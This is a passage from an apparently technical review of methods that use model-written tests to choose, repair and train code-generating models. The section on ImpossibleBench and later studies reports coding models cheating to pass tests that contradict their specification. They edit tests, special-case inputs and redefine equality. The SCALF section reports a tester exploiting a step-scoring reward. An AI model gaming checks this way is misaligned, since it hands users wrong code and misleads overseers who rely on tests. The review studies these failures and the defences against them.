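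Results for ordinary models roughly fit this theory. On Codeforces problems, the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote correct tests only 20.7% of the time, but choosing among 16 programs with 16 of these tests raised the share of problems solved from 7.3% to 12.5%. A smaller Qwen coding model wrote correct tests 12.9% of the time on CodeContests, close to the threshold, and gained only one point, from 22.8% to 23.8%. On Codeforces, only 7.2% of that model's tests were correct, yet selection still raised its score from 6.7% to 9.1%. Error rates differ between models and problems, so an average of 7% may include a few problems on which most of the tests were correct.

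### When coder and tester make the same mistake

CURE's calculation assumes independent errors, but wrong tests tend to cluster on the same problems, as section 3 described. Suppose a model misreads one problem in five and understands the rest perfectly. If its tests for the misread problems are all wrong, 80% of its tests are still correct, far more than one in eight. But on a misread problem, any program with the same misreading passes every test, and a correct program fails the tests that depend on the misreading.

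The 9.1% value of p_00 roughly measures shared errors, since it is how often a wrong program and a wrong test agreed. Because it is an average, it doesn't show whether the agreements were spread evenly across problems or concentrated on a few.

CodeT, which also uses tests to choose programs, provides more direct evidence. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the model had written a correct program, but CodeT ranked a group of wrong ones first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined these cases by hand and attributed about 20% to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

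In one ambiguous case, a program had to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum(first index value, last index value)" was odd or even. The phrase means the first number plus the last, but four programs added up the whole list, and they passed 138 of the model's own tests.

A tester that sees a wrong program may also copy its mistakes, as section 3 described. In a further experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues removed information from the problem descriptions or made the wording vaguer. Tests written from these weakened descriptions alone still caught about 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the faulty program. So when choosing among programs, it's safer to ask for tests in a new conversation that doesn't include them.

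Some systems show the tester the candidates anyway, to get tests aimed at their weaknesses. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) analyses a method that writes several tests for each candidate and runs every candidate on all of them. The analysis allows tests to vary in quality, but it still assumes that they are independent and that every input is valid. If the tester copies a candidate's bugs into its tests, each wrong candidate adds tests to the pool that it is itself likely to pass.

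#### Problems with several correct answers

CURE's condition also assumes that correct programs fail every wrong test. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) makes the related assumption that all correct programs behave identically. Neither assumption holds when a problem has several correct answers. In section 3's example, a program must return any two positive integers that add up to 10, but the test accepts only 3 and 7. A correct program that returns 3 and 7 passes this wrong test, while one that returns 1 and 9 fails it.

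Sun and colleagues point out that a flawed test like this can still help. It is useful for ranking if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones do. If a third of the correct programs return 3 and 7, and most of the wrong programs return pairs that don't add up to 10, the test favours correct programs on average. But it would still rank a wrong program that prints 3 and 7 whatever total it receives above a correct program that returns 1 and 9.

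### CodeT's groups of programs

CodeT was an early attempt to cope with unreliable tests by also counting how many programs agree. In its main experiments, a model writes 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem, without seeing any example tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT returns any program from the highest-scoring group. The idea is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so a large group is more likely to be right.

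In one HumanEval problem, a program must check whether every number in a list is below a limit. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed 218. Picking the program that passed the most tests would therefore have given a wrong one. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they passed, so it chose a correct program, with a score of 13,298 against 6,780.

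The same rule caused the error in the sorting problem. The four programs that added up the whole list each passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three programs that added the first and last numbers, as intended, each passed 158 tests but scored only 3 × 158 = 474 because there was one fewer program in the group.

CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen program from 47.0% to 65.8% with the strongest model that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried. Grouping programs by their outputs alone and choosing one from the largest group reached 55.1%, so the tests' expected results helped even though some were wrong. On CodeContests, where the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, CodeT raised the score only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

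Weaker models solved more problems when CodeT used tests written by a stronger model. InCoder, a small model from 2022, solved 34.4% of the problems in MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, when CodeT used InCoder's own tests, and 50.3% when it used tests from the strongest model. Those tests were more accurate, but they also came from a different model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the code and tests sharing fewer mistakes.

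Writing hundreds of tests can take a lot of compute. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT with up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval, but only up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, where the problems and solutions are longer.

#### Giving tests different weights

Later methods use the same table of passes and failures in other ways. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) treats several of these rules, including CodeT's, as estimates of the probability that a program is correct. Chen, Hong and colleagues calculate which combination of correct programs and correct tests would best explain the table, given prior beliefs about the error rates. Their method's relative improvement over the best existing rule was up to 12% on average and up to 50% in the hardest settings, where few programs were correct. *Consistency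 Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's procedure, using the agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests.

ACES, the method of Sun and colleagues, gives each test its own weight. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by their results on the others, and checks whether the programs that pass that test tend to rank higher. The test gets more weight if they do, and little or none if it contradicts the ranking. One version of ACES repeats the process with the new weights. With about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, this version raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 80.5% with simple counting to 84.2%. On the version of HumanEval with stricter official tests, the share rose from 69.5% to 74.4%.

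The extra computation is negligible because the system needs no further programs or tests. But ACES weights each test by its agreement with the rest, so if most tests reflect the same misreading, the few correct tests will contradict the ranking and lose weight.

### Inputs that separate two programs

S*, which Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) present in a paper of the same name, doesn't ask the tester to predict the right answer. A coder first writes 16 programs and revises each of them up to twice, using the few public tests that come with the problem. The system then chooses a program as follows:

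1. A model writes some inputs, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs on them.
2. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each, and the model writes inputs on which those two should differ.
3. The system runs both programs. The model sees the outputs and decides which program is better.
4. The system returns a program from the group that wins the most comparisons.

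For triple-sum, the model might compare a program that returns (-2, 1, 1) once for [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with one that returns it twice. It only has to recognize that the second program's output breaks a rule. If it has misread the rule, though, it will choose the wrong program, just as a tester with the same misreading would write a wrong test.

Li, Cao and colleagues compared four ways to choose among eight programs after the revisions. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved with each of four coders. "Generated tests" means counting how many complete tests from GPT-4o mini each program passed, and "written judgement" means that a model compared the programs without running them on new inputs.

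| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| Generated tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| Written judgement | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| S* | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 57.5 |

Generated tests improved slightly on public tests alone, and S* added about two points more. The paper concludes that generated tests don't help, but it prints their average as 53.1 when the four results average 55.3. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two may be partly chance.

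The whole system gained much more because it also revises the programs. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 9.1% to 23.0%. Perfect selection from the same programs would have raised the score to 28.5%, so the system sometimes had a correct program but didn't choose it.

Comparing every pair can take many model calls. If 16 programs all behave differently, S* makes 120 comparisons. Ouyang and Chen (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, avoid these calls by using a fuzzer to generate the inputs and grouping programs by how they behave. They report that their method matches or outperforms other leading methods while using a fraction of the time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The method relies on agreement among programs, so it can still choose a wrong program when many share the same mistake.

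### Improving programs and tests together

S* depends on public tests to revise its programs, and an ordinary developer may not have any. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts without trusted tests and improves its programs and tests together, without training the model.

The model first lists possible ways to solve the problem and how each might go wrong. From these ideas it writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs, half of them aimed at likely mistakes and half chosen more freely. It works out each expected result four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three of the answers agree. The system then repeats four steps for up to five rounds:

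1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. Among the tests that at least one program passes, it replaces the one with the fewest passes, in case that test shares a mistake with the programs that pass it.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving out any that all of them pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails, since these can't help to rank the programs.

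At the end, the system keeps the programs that pass the most tests. If several are tied, it runs them on new inputs and chooses from the group whose outputs agree most.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CoSPlay raised the share of problems solved across four collections from 22.1% with ordinary best-of-16 selection to 33.2%. CodeT's rule reached only 22.9% with the same programs and tests. The share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and most of the improvement seems to come from these better tests. Hu, Liu and colleagues solved 31.9% of the problems when they used CoSPlay's final tests to choose among programs from the original model.

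The researchers also compared methods on three smaller samples of 200 problems each, without public tests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and how many thousands of tokens the model generated per problem. SFS, a competing method, searches for better programs by repeatedly revising them. The reduced version of CoSPlay doesn't use repeated answers or update the tests.

| Method | 7B model: solved | 7B model: tokens | 14B model: solved | 14B model: tokens |
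|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 22.7 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.6 |
| Best-of-16 | 26.5 | 24 | 36.8 | 22 |
| Best-of-256 | 22.5 | 745 | 40.3 | 710 |
| S*, three rounds | 20.5 | 24 | 31.7 | 24 |
| SFS, 20 rounds | 31.0 | 18 | 36.3 | 19 |
| CoSPlay, reduced | 32.5 | 90 | 41.5 | 111 |
| CoSPlay | 37.2 | 682 | 45.0 | 839 |

Increasing the pool from 16 programs and 16 tests to 256 of each helped the larger model but not the smaller one. We would expect this from CURE's condition, since only about 15% of the smaller model's tests were correct, compared with 32% of the larger model's. A larger pool also contains more wrong programs that might score well by luck. With the smaller model, S* did worse than no selection, probably because it revised programs to pass wrong tests.

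CoSPlay solved the most problems with both models, but with the smaller model it used about 28 times as many tokens as best-of-16. SFS came within about six points of CoSPlay on that model with less than 3% of the tokens. CoSPlay's extra token use is easier to justify on hard problems with a strong model. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average only from 65.7% to 68.2%, but raised its score on Codeforces problems from 39.3% to 50.0%.

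CoSPlay can also discard its best test. If only one of the 16 triple-sum programs avoids returning the same triple twice, it may be the only one to pass the test on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The test would then look the most suspicious in step 2, and the system would replace it. If none of the programs were correct, they might all fail the test, and step 4 would remove it. Hu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a test with few passes isn't necessarily wrong, but without a trusted answer, the system can't distinguish a rare correct program from an unusual mistake.

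## Sending failing tests back to the coder

Choosing among programs only works if at least one of them is correct. If none is, a system can show the coder a failing test and ask for a fix.

### The repair loop

Most repair systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. The attacker writes a test, and the system runs it on the program.
2. If the program fails, the coder receives the input, the expected result and the result the program actually returned.
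3. The coder looks for the cause and revises the program.
4. The system reruns the test, ideally along with all the earlier ones, since the revision may have broken something that used to work.
5. If a test still fails, the coder tries again, up to a fixed number of revisions.

Suppose a leap-year program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It fails a test on 1900 because it returns "yes" when the correct answer is "no". The coder adds a rule that years divisible by 100 aren't leap years. The program now passes the test but gives the wrong answer for 2000, which it used to get right. A second test, on 2000, catches the new mistake, and the coder adds the exception for years divisible by 400.

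If the program was correct from the start but a test wrongly expects "yes" for 1900, the coder receives the same kind of message and may delete the rule about centuries. The program then passes the test but is wrong about 1800, 1900 and 2100. In a repair loop, such a test can ruin the only correct program the system has, whereas it would lower a correct program's score by only one point if the system chose among programs by counting passes.

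### UTGen and UTDebug

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, by Prasad and colleagues, presents UTGen, a way to train a tester, and UTDebug, a repair loop designed for unreliable tests.

Prasad and colleagues build training examples from problems that already have correct solutions. A model adds errors to each solution and proposes inputs, and the system keeps the inputs for which the faulty and correct programs give different outputs. The correct program supplies the expected result, and the model explains why that result is right. The tester then learns to produce the input, the explanation and the result from only the specification and the faulty program.

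The evaluation of the trained testers used 170 faulty programs that already passed between 50% and 95% of their tests. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an input attack rate of 26% when it wrote tests from the specification alone and 40% when it was asked to break the program. But its output accuracy fell from 57% to 41%, so its attack rate rose only from 13.5% to 14.7%. Training raised the output accuracy to 58% and the attack rate to 20.2%.

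Even after training, about four in five of the tests either missed the bug or had the wrong expected result. UTDebug has two safeguards against such tests. First, the model works out the expected result eight times. The system uses the most common answer, or discards the test if no answer gets more than half the votes. Second, the system generates several tests in each round but shows the coder only one failing test. It accepts the coder's edit only if the program passes more of the whole set than before, and otherwise restores the earlier version.

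The table shows the percentage of faulty programs that two Qwen models repaired in three rounds, with three tests per round. The "hard" columns cover the 170 programs described above, and the others cover a broader set of 325. In the first row, the model had no tests and used its own criticism of the program instead.

| Feedback | 7B, all | 7B, hard | 32B, all | 32B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own criticism | 23.1 | 16.5 | 39.1 | 32.9 |
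| Tests from the specification alone | 34.8 | 17.1 | 49.5 | 22.9 |
| Tests from an untrained attacker | 32.9 | 24.1 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Tests from UTGen | 37.5 | 29.4 | 54.2 | 45.3 |

UTGen's tests led to the most repairs in every column, but other tests did not always beat criticism. On the hard programs, the larger model's repair rate was 10 points lower with tests written from the specification alone than with no tests. Those tests exposed few of the subtle bugs, and a program that passes all its tests gets no further repair.

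The vote mattered more than the check on edits. With the 7B model on the broader set, removing the vote cut UTGen's score from 37.5% to 26.2%, while removing the check cut it to 34.4%. Without the vote, UTGen's tests did worse than tests written from the specification alone, which scored 30.8%. UTGen picks harder inputs, so leaving its answers uncorrected lowers its score more.

All the programs in these experiments started out faulty, so the scores are little evidence of how often UTDebug would damage a correct program. Such damage is a serious risk when a coder's first attempt is usually right.

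### When the test contradicts the specification

A coder that receives a wrong test doesn't have to satisfy it. If the test treats 1900 as a leap year, for example, the coder could check the specification and report the mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models instead violate the specification to pass tests that conflict with it.

They had a model alter the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports ("issues") from open-source Python projects, so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the specification. One problem is to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 with k = 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3.

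The "one-off" version changes a single expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original assertion and adds another that contradicts it, so that the same call must return both 2 and 3, for example. For the SWE-bench problems, Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if both the unrepaired code and the known correct repair failed it, which left 349 issues in each version. They did not apply this check to the LiveCodeBench versions, which have 103 problems each.

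The instructions told the models to put the specification first, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. In the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48%. In the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

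The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, despite the instructions.
- They wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer it wanted.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, and returned a different answer the second time.
- They changed what "equal" means. GPT-5 once returned a special object that compared as equal to any piece of text.

In the conflicting version, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

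A pass in the conflicting version is strong evidence of a trick, because no legitimate program returns two different answers to the same call. A pass in the one-off version is weaker evidence, because issue reports often leave out details that the project's tests require, and a coder might mistake the altered value for an unwritten requirement. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified such a change as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, though the program was wrong in either case.

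The models cheated far less on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off problems. This may be because contest problems define the right answer more completely. Another possible reason is that the models had no tools in that experiment, and most of them cheated more when they had some. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the cheating, since on SWE-bench the models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy issues than of hard ones.

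#### Newer models

The *ImpossibleBench* rates come from 2025 models. Anthropic has since run its own test with impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of them and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports how often agents broke the rules of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of issues, in runs that passed. Claude Fable 5 broke them in 36 of its 49 passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 71 of 104. Their successors broke the rules much less often, Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 of 36 passes and GPT-6 Astra in none of 96. These figures cover any kind of rule-breaking on ordinary tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to a test that contradicts its specification.

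### Tests that the coder writes for itself

Coding agents often write tests for their own repairs, without a separate attacker. On real projects, these tests seem to make little difference to how many issues the agents solve.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) examines 5,000 attempts at the issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Since these models differ in many other ways, the researchers also compared each model with itself under different instructions. They asked two models that wrote tests less often to write them, and told two that wrote them frequently not to.

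| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others. The two models that had to stop writing tests both did slightly worse, though for Kimi the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Writing tests may therefore help a little, but Kimi read nearly twice as much text when it wrote them. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests, which probably limited the harm from not writing new ones.

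Many of these files were hardly tests in the sense used here. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that printed a value and only about five that checked one per issue. A printed value can help an agent understand the code, but the agent still has to decide whether the value is right.

#### Luu's 26 instructions

Perhaps agents would gain more from a better testing method. *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (Luu, September 2026) compared 26 instructions on one large task, writing a Rust implementation of the compression format Zstd. Some named a method, such as fuzzing, property-based testing or test-driven development (TDD), in which the programmer writes a failing test before the code that passes it. Others named tools for formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically. One was just to make no mistakes, and the default condition had no extra instruction.

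GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the task 80 times under each instruction at each of two effort settings. The score was the share of attempts that passed every hidden test. Luu explains in an earlier comparison using the same task that these tests cover cases that follow fairly easily from the format's specification, not extreme corner cases.

No instruction did dramatically better than the rest, and the default did well above average. At the higher effort setting, fuzzing and property-based testing tended to do well and formal methods tended to do poorly. Results at medium effort were more mixed. TDD did badly, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence.

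The agents' work helps explain this. They often wrote their usual tests inside a framework meant for another method, and with formal methods they mostly proved irrelevant properties. So the comparison measures how well agents do when someone names a method for them to use, which may differ from what the method can do when a skilled person applies it. Luu also warns against reading much into the exact order. With 80 attempts, a score near 50% could easily be off by 10 points by chance.

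The result for TDD conflicts with some practical advice. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison (2026) recommends telling agents to use TDD, as a short instruction that gets better results. But agents don't reliably follow it. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes a small comparison in which agents wrote the program first or never checked that the new test failed. Even with a carefully worded prompt, every session had some of these lapses.

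### Tests from another agent

A separate tester at least has the fresh start that helped models catch more faults in the experiments of Konstantinou and colleagues.

In September 2026, Four Signals' *AI-Generated Tests Can Make Coding Agents Worse. Here's How to Check Yours* reported that weak tests lowered a coding agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.9 percentage points. The piece summarises a blog post about a preprint, and its figure matches one in *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which also found that better tests helped the same agent.

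In ExecCritic, a tester reads the issue and the unrepaired code but never sees the coder's work. It has five tries to write a test that fails on the unrepaired code, and the system then freezes that test. The coder writes a repair. If the repair passes, the system submits it. If it fails, the coder sees the test's output and can revise up to five times, or submit anyway if it judges the test to be wrong. When the tester produces no usable test, the system submits the first repair.

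One of the issues required Django to raise an error when a certain argument was not a set. The coder's first repair skipped the check whenever the argument was empty, so an empty list got through. The frozen test used an empty list and failed. The coder changed the condition to skip the check only when the argument was missing, and the repair passed.

Tao and colleagues kept the coder the same and changed the source of the tests. The table gives results for a small open-weight Qwen model, before and after training as a coder. The second column shows how often each tester wrote a test that failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the project's own repair. The last row uses the benchmark's official tests, which a real agent wouldn't have.

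| Source of tests | Tester's success | Issues solved, untrained coder | Issues solved, trained coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Repairs that pass the test are left unchanged, so the 3.9-point loss must come mainly from correct repairs that failed a wrong test and got worse when revised. Requiring the test to fail on the unrepaired code does little to prevent this, because a test that expects an impossible result fails on that code too.

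Tests began to help this coder somewhere between success rates of 22% and 62%. By CURE's condition in section 5, selection among programs can work once about one test in eight is correct. The two measures differ, but repair seems to need considerably better tests than selection does. This makes sense because a coder that revises in response to a single wrong test has no other tests to outweigh it.

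Strong models can also gain from a separate tester. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the official tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little of what SWE-bench Pro issues require. The typical issue there has three official tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified.

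Writing the tests and revising the code takes extra computation. The study doesn't show whether a coder working alone could have made the same gains with that computation.

### Rules for a disputed test

When a coder disputes a test, the system needs a rule for deciding whether the test is wrong. Researchers have evaluated some possible rules, but mostly one at a time and on older models.

**The coder may dispute a test but not change it.** Any correction should come from the tester or a person. Zhong and colleagues tried making the tests read-only, which worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that mostly cheated by editing them. Read-only access didn't stop a coder from recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. In a repair loop, the coder still needs some information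 about a failure to act on it. ExecCritic also freezes its tests, but its main results don't separate the effect of freezing from that of using a second agent.

Coders need to be told explicitly that the specification takes priority over the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Stricter wording helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

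**Evidence about the expected result should come from outside the program being tested.** Section 3 describes the main sources, such as a trusted reference or a model that hasn't seen the program. UTDebug's results support voting on the expected result and checking each edit against several tests.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, point out that a test that fails on the unrepaired code and passes on an accepted repair can still reject other correct repairs or accept incorrect ones. They therefore also judge tests on a large collection of repairs by coding agents, some correct and some not. A team could do the same on a small scale by running a disputed test on several different repairs it already trusts.

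**If the specification doesn't settle the question, the coder should ask a person.** *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 SWE-bench issues, 10% of which lacked information that a solver needed, such as a required name or the exact wording of a message. If nobody has told the coder the exact wording of an error message, it can only guess, and so can a second model.

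Zhong and colleagues let the coder submit a short phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the attempt. On the conflicting SWE-bench issues, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a team can't assume that a coder will flag a task whenever it should. Having another model look for cheating is only a partial safeguard, since such monitors caught between 42% and 65% of the cases on the SWE-bench problems.

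**The loop should stop after a few failed revisions.** More attempts give the coder more chances to find a real repair, but also more chances to make the code satisfy a wrong test. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing repeated submissions raised the models' average solve rate on ordinary SWE-bench issues from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on issues whose tests contradicted the description.

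It also matters which version of the code is kept at that point. ExecCritic submits the latest version, which may be worse than the first if the test was wrong. UTDebug goes back to the earlier version whenever an edit doesn't improve results on the whole set of tests. When a test is disputed, a cautious team could keep the version from before the dispute and send it to a person along with the test, though none of these studies measured how well that works.

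## Training a tester to break code

Most of the testers described so far are general-purpose models prompted to write tests. UTGen, from section 6, instead learned by imitating good examples. A tester can also learn through reinforcement learning, where what it learns depends on how its tests are scored.

### Scoring three tests

Section 1 gave three tests for a triple-sum program that sometimes returns the same triple twice. The table shows how many points each test would earn under four possible rewards.

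| Test | Correct result | Program fails | Both together | Correct result, plus a second point for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], expects (-2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| [0, 0, 0, 0], expects (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4], expects (-1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a tester is rewarded only for correct tests, the four zeros score as well as the test that finds the bug. The tester would drift towards inputs like the four zeros, because their answers are easier to get right, and it could even copy the examples printed in the problem statement. If it is rewarded whenever a program fails its test, the wrong test scores as well as the good one. The tester then has no reason to solve the problem, since nearly every program will fail a test with a nonsensical expected answer.

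The third reward matches exactly what we want, but a weak tester may rarely receive it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method from section 1, reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so if every attempt in a group scores zero, the model learns nothing from that group. If 1% of a tester's attempts succeed and each group has 16 attempts, about 85% of the groups will contain no success.

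The fourth reward gives partial credit. In a group of these three tests, the first would get an advantage of about 1.2, the second 0 and the third −1.2. The tester learns that an easy, correct test is better than a wrong one but worse than one that finds the bug.

### ATGen

Li, Dai and colleagues use this kind of reward in ATGen, whose trade-off between accuracy and attacks was covered in section 3. The tester, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters, reads a problem and a faulty program and writes one test. The system runs a reference solution on the test's input, and the tester earns credit if its expected result matches the solution's output. It earns the same amount again if the faulty program also crashes or returns a different result. It earns a third equal amount for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

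The researchers took 3,000 problems from APPS and Codeforces and had GPT-4o mini write faulty programs for them. This gave 16,822 pairs of problem and program for training and 911 for evaluation. With a fixed set of programs, though, a tester that improves soon has little left to learn from the bugs it can already find. ATGen therefore replaces programs as training goes on:

1. The tester writes a test for a faulty program.
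2. If the test is correct and the program fails it, GPT-4o mini writes new solutions to the same problem.
3. The system looks for a solution that passes the tester's test but fails at least one human-written test.
4. If it finds one, that program replaces the old one in the training data.

A tester might learn to try [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] on every triple-sum program, then receive one that handles repeated values correctly but crashes on a list of two numbers.

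GPT-4o mini sees only the problem and tries to solve it. Asking for a program with a bug that the test misses would take less computation, but bugs planted on request may not resemble the mistakes that models make by accident. The search for natural mistakes often fails. With up to 10 tries per program, the share of these harder programs was 17.1%. It rose to 23.0% with 20 tries and only to 23.7% with 30.

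Li, Dai and colleagues also tried a version that looks for a replacement for every program, including those the tester hadn't yet broken. The table compares both versions with other testers, in percent. The hardest third contains the bugs that an untrained Qwen2.5 7B model found least often.

| Tester | Output accuracy | Attack rate | Attack rate, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 26.6 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
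| UTGen 7B | 31.8 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| ATGen 7B, fixed programs | 71.6 | 34.0 | 18.4 |
| ATGen 7B, replacing every program | 75.0 | 34.6 | 19.7 |
| ATGen 7B, replacing broken programs | 74.4 | 37.0 | 21.1 |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The attack rate rose by 22.6 points from the untrained model to the best version of ATGen, and 19.7 of those points came from training on a fixed set of broken programs. Replacing those programs added three points, or 27 more successful attacks out of 911. The benefit to accuracy looks a little more reliable. Across three training set-ups, replacing the programs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.7 points, while the input attack rate rose in two and fell in the third.

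#### A second comparison

In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained UTGen and ATGen on a different set of problems, with faulty programs that people had submitted to contest sites. They also trained two other testers, one with plain reinforcement learning and one with their own method, SCALF. All the testers in the table have 7 billion parameters, and the figures are attack rates in percent. MBPP+Fix (Hard) is the set of 170 subtly faulty programs on which Prasad and colleagues evaluated UTGen.

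| Tester | CodeContests+ | TestCase-Eval | MBPP+Fix (Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.0 | 4.6 | 18.8 |
| UTGen | 11.0 | 4.9 | 20.6 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 9.0 | 27.1 |
| ATGen | 25.9 | 9.2 | 28.2 |
| SCALF | 28.8 | 11.4 | 31.2 |

Supplying programs adversarially made almost no difference here. Out of 437 programs, ATGen broke three more than plain reinforcement learning did. It broke eight more out of 3,341 and two more out of 170. Gan and colleagues may not have tuned ATGen as carefully as their own method, but in ATGen's original results, too, most of the gain came from something other than the adversarial supply of programs.

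SCALF also learns from tests whose input exposes the bug but whose stated result is wrong. The reference solution supplies the correct result, and a copy of the model that has seen it acts as teacher to the model that hasn't. Only about 8% to 12% of attempts qualified, yet adding this step to plain reinforcement learning raised the attack rate on CodeContests+ from 25.2% to 28.4%. The new tester fully succeeded on 30% of the programs for which the tester trained with reinforcement learning alone had found a breaking input but stated the wrong result.

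The other part of SCALF is a second model that scores each step of the tester's reasoning, so that a good analysis of the bug can earn a higher reward than a careless one. These scores are easy to exploit. When they applied to every attempt, one response gave "Logical flaw." as its whole analysis of the bug and left the other sections empty. With this setup, the attack rate on CodeContests+ was 23.3%, lower than without step scores. Gan and colleagues got 27.7% by giving step scores only to tests that were correct and broke the program.

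#### Using ATGen's tests

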